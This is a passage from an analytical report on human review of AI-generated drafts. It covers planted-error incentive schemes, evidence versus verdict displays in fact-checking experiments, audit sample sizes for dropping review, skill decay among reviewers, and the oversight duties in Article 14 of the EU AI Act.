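e = ρ × b

The draft error rate no longer affects e. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of 10 keeps e at 0.5. This costs the employer an average of 0.25 per draft, plus the work of preparing the planted errors, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

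Planted errors also give the employer a running estimate of the catch rate, which records of ordinary work can't provide. And they make errors less rare, which may weaken the low-prevalence effect. If 5% of drafts contain planted errors and 0.1% contain natural ones, a reviewer meets about 50 planted errors for every natural one. This is consistent with the experiment that Miyazaki cites, in which a short run with many targets reduced misses, although the participants also got feedback on their answers.

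The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors. Suppose 80% of them look wrong at a glance, perhaps because their writer chose silly mistakes. The reviewer then collects most of the bonuses without searching, and effort earns a bonus only on the remaining 20%, so e drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The reviewer now catches 82% of planted errors and 10% of natural ones. An employer who looked only at the planted errors would see the catch rate rise from 50% to 82% and conclude that review had improved.

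Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors realistic. One is to alter a correct AI output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. The other is to reuse real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past. These look natural, but because someone caught them, they may be easier to spot than the mistakes that escape. Lijo had a similar problem in the experiment with an AI reviewer. The reviewer was best at catching planted figures taken from another company, which left the same number in the draft twice.

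In the model, reviewers never wrongly override a correct draft. This omission matters more for bonuses tied to planted errors than for ordinary accuracy pay. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each planted error corrected, and loses nothing for spoiling a correct draft, has a reason to change anything doubtful. To counter this, an employer would need to deduct some pay for changes to drafts known to be correct.

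So far the support for the scheme is theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested it on survey and protein data, with simulated reviewers who followed the assumed effort formula. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%, but the aim was to estimate averages and ratios across a dataset. Real reviewers also may not respond to a bonus the way Yin and colleagues assumed. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command shows that planted items can be used to measure how well people check, but the test offered no bonus for refusing the command.

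### Making errors easier to find

Bonuses make reviewers search longer, while better tools help them find more errors in the same time. In the search model, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the escape rate, because reviewers then have reason to keep searching until a remaining error is half as likely as when they would have stopped before.

Lijo calculates that faster checking reduces the total time lost, including time spent on escaped errors, whenever drafts are bad enough to be worth checking. But it may also make reviews longer. With the numbers in Lijo's example, a small increase in checking speed shortens reviews only if more than about 2.4% of drafts are wrong. A manager who judged a new tool by review times alone might therefore scrap one that reduces the total time lost.

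A tool can also change how reliable reviewers think the drafts are. Suppose a display halves the time needed to find an error but looks so authoritative that reviewers think errors are ten times rarer than they are. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer checks for about two minutes, and 4.2% of the finished drafts contain an error. Without the display, a reviewer who knew the true error rate would have left errors in 0.85% of them.

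Experiments suggest that this risk is real and depends on whether a display gives people evidence or a verdict. In the largest, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. They also built an AI checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a rating with a level of confidence.

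The AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. A majority vote of people, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the vote was right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people judging the 280 sentences could also see the AI's search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

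Jain and colleagues tried ten versions of the display. Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's rating, confidence or explanation led people to rely too much on the AI. As people got better at the task with practice, evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed a conclusion made them less accurate. A one-day trial could therefore make a verification tool look better than it is.

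Sending people only the doubtful cases also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unread. Based on the published percentages, the checker got about 236 sentences wrong. People judged only 280 sentences, which included about 111 of those errors. The other 125 went through without review, so no display could have helped people catch them.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between evidence and explanations in a task closer to office work. Participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. Some participants had only the full article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and others read an AI's explanation of the answer.

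Both aids made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, while people with the explanations missed more errors. The full article may still have been better for complicated answers, since three paragraphs can leave out something important.

The result is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An AI that looked for faults might have done better. Irons and colleagues also used far more errors than a reviewer of good drafts would see, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the paragraphs would keep people checking when nearly everything is right.

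Another approach is to ask people questions that make them think before they approve. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing, along with the draft it produced. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Questions about what would happen if a step in the plan changed worked less well, and asking both kinds may have been counterproductive. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an employer who chose between them by asking staff would probably pick the less effective kind.

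### How many clean drafts it takes to stop checking

In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But an employer can estimate the error rate only by checking drafts, so it is difficult to know when the rate has fallen that low.

Suppose the true rate were exactly 0.85%. The chance that k audited drafts would all be clean is (1 − 0.0085)^k, which falls to 5% at k = 352. An unbroken run of 352 clean audits therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 0.85%. For any low threshold q†, the number of clean audits needed is about

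3/q†

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which comes from allowing a one-in-20 chance of being wrong.

Even an AI accurate enough to go without review can fail this test. If 0.5% of its drafts are wrong, review isn't worth the effort, but the chance of 352 clean audits in a row is only 17%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 70%. An employer who finds one error can continue auditing if the plan allowed for this from the beginning, but would need about 560 audits in total to support the same claim.

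The number of clean audits needed to justify dropping review also rises with the damage an error does. If an escaped error took 100 hours to sort out instead of ten, the threshold would drop to 0.08%, and it would take about 3,600 clean audits to show that the drafts' error rate was below it.

The audits must also be thorough. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. The result also applies only to the kind of task the auditors sampled, so a clean record on quarterly briefs is poor evidence about contracts. A new version of the AI may also make new mistakes.

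Review was useless in one case in Lijo's experiment. One AI drafted 20 financial briefs, and a more capable AI checked every figure, found no errors and missed none. The more capable AI also wrote the same briefs alone without an error. Drafting and checking cost 2.2 times as much as that and took 3.2 times as long. Across the whole experiment, the drafting AI produced 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs are independent. A full check paid for itself only at an error rate of 4.5% or more, so the employer in the example could have skipped review. However, the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they provide less evidence than 140 independent briefs would.

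### More drafts and harder errors

More errors can escape even at a low escape rate if people use the AI to produce more work. The table gives figures for a team with Lijo's costs and calibrated reviewers.

| | Drafts per month | Draft error rate | Escape rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 1,000 | 10% | 0.85% | 8.5 |
| Much better AI, twice the drafts | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10 |
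| Better AI, twice the drafts, errors take twice as long to find | 2,000 | 2% | 1.7% | 34 |

In the second row, drafts are 20 times more reliable and the finished work is more accurate, yet slightly more errors escape review each month. When volume doubles, the number of escaped errors rises unless the escape rate falls by at least half. In the last row, the remaining errors are harder to find, so reviewers sensibly give up on more of them, and the number that escape quadruples.

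Suppose each error in the last row also does five times as much damage. A calibrated reviewer would then go back to checking each draft for about 18 minutes. About seven errors would escape each month, but they would do as much harm as 33 of the old ones. Review would take about 600 hours a month, compared with about 205 before the AI improved. A team might well not have those hours, since at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew only half as fast as the number of pull requests.

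An increase in escaped errors isn't always a loss. Total errors go down if the additional drafts replace work that people did by hand with an error rate of 3%, but if the drafts are reports that nobody needed, no benefit offsets their errors.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models why workers tend to take less care as they produce more. A worker has limited capacity and divides it between taking more care with each project and finishing more projects. When the AI improves, the worker shifts towards finishing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, total performance still rises. A worker who overrates the AI takes too little care, and over some range a better AI then lowers total performance. A worker who underrates it still gains from each improvement, but more slowly.

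Qi and Wang suggest that firms correct workers' beliefs about the AI, or charge part of the cost of using it to workers' own budgets, which would push them towards fewer and better projects. Charging the full cost works only while the AI is cheap, because workers would not use an expensive one. Correcting beliefs helps when workers overrate the AI, but it can reduce a firm's profit when they underrate it, since the firm may have been benefiting from their extra care. The model is not based on data, and it is not known which of these cases is common.

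### Keeping the skill to take over

People who rarely do the work themselves may lose the ability to judge it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides what share h of a task to route through a worker instead of leaving it to the AI. The paper calls h the worker's engagement. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then has to do the task unaided.

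This π covers only occasions when the AI plainly cannot do the job, such as an outage or a request beyond its abilities, whereas the draft error rate q also covers errors that nobody notices.

In the model, workers learn from being engaged when the AI sometimes fails, at a rate proportional to φπh. They forget when they leave the work to the AI, at a rate proportional to γ(1 − h). Here φ (phi) measures how fast they learn and γ (gamma) how fast they forget. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

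h = γ/(φπ + γ)

With φ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the worker needs to be engaged in 50% of the work if the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% if it fails 1% of the time. The share rises because a more reliable AI gives fewer failures to practise on to the worker, who still forgets as quickly as before.

In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) interprets h as the share of cases that people must work themselves, and puts it at 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. These figures depend on rates of learning and forgetting that Bauer set partly by judgment, so they aren't estimates in the usual sense. In Singh and colleagues' model, engagement can also mean a deeper review, so 91% doesn't necessarily mean that people do nine-tenths of the work by hand.

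The formula depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct output. Bauer calculates that if checking a correct draft teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, then with φ = 1 and γ = 0.1 the required share is only 15% at a 10% failure rate and 17% at 1%, so greater reliability barely raises it. If checking teaches a tenth as much, the share rises from 34% to 48%.

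Bauer thinks people learn little from checking, and cites a study in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The study shows how easily a wrong suggestion can mislead people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would learn from checking a correct one. Bauer regards how much they learn from such checks as the most valuable number for future research to measure.

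Some evidence suggests that skills do fade. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, and Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the decline.

Regular practice without AI might prevent some of this. In a simulation from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), taking a highly capable AI away 25% of the time raised people's long-run ability from 0.127 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of that effect comes from the simulation's assumptions about learning. Singh and colleagues mention milder measures that institutions already use, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to the AI, or to commit to a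 judgment before they see its answer.

These measures may not be worth paying for, because a more reliable AI makes skill less useful to the firm as well as harder to maintain. In the simplest version of Singh and colleagues' model, where workers can't change jobs, a firm that expects fewer failures serves its own interests by engaging its workers less. It engages the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm may instead engage its more skilled workers, since a job that builds valuable skills helps attract and keep them.

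### A weaker AI, or no reviewer

If good AI makes reviewers careless, an employer might consider using a worse one. The simple pay model shows what that would require. Suppose the reward is fixed at 5 per correct draft, so reviewers make more effort when drafts are worse. The last column assumes that even full effort catches only 90% of errors.

| Draft error rate | Escape rate if full effort catches everything | Escape rate if full effort catches 90% |
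|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.96% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 0% | 3.8% |

In the middle column, the worst AI leads to perfect finished work, because a 20% error rate makes reviewers check everything, and they are assumed to catch every error. Dell'Acqua's theory gets its U shape from the same assumption. With slightly imperfect reviewers, drafts wrong 1% of the time lead to much better finished work than drafts wrong 20% of the time, and take far less effort to review. A weak AI can still lead to better work than a middling one, but an employer with access to a very good AI gains nothing by avoiding it.

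Making the AI's errors more predictable is a better idea, and doesn't require making it worse. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that organisations benefit when an AI is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people then know where to look. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten errors. If the errors could be anywhere, a calibrated reviewer whose repairs and escaped errors take as much time as Lijo's spends 0.8 minutes on each draft and misses 8.5 errors. If all ten are in a known group of 100 drafts, the reviewer spends 12.3 minutes on each of those, ignores the rest and misses fewer than one error. Checking takes about 20 hours instead of 13, but the total time lost, including to repairs and escaped errors, drops from about 98 hours to 31.

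Confidence only partly predicts where real AI systems make errors. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the checker was wrong about 40% of the time on the sentences where it was least confident and about 8% of the time on the rest, but the rest still contained more than half of its errors.

Collins makes the opposite proposal, removing the reviewer from simple prediction tasks, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse with the 85% accurate AI than it would have done alone. Rare errors strengthen the case for removal, because wrong overrides can easily outweigh the errors that people catch. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches half the errors fixes one draft in every 2,000, and makes the finished work worse overall if they spoil more than one.

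This comparison treats every error alike. Review can still be worthwhile if the errors people catch are much more harmful than the ones they introduce, for example if they catch a wrong dose but make a sentence clumsier. The case for removing people also depends on how they check. It is strongest where they can only offer a second opinion that is worse than the AI's, and weakest where they can settle the matter with a quick lookup.

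### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European Union law will limit how far some organisations can go in removing people from review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in recruitment and many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

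The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Under Article 14, oversight should suit the risks and the setting, but there is no minimum catch rate or checking time, and a person doesn't generally have to read every output. An organisation could therefore review a sample, or only the doubtful cases, if that made oversight effective. Awareness of over-reliance probably won't be enough by itself, since some students in Manzey and colleagues' study still didn't check properly despite a warning.

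The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Checking separately may matter as much as the number of people, since the second inspectors in the chemical-checking experiment that Cymek describes kept up their effort only when they couldn't see their partner's ratings.
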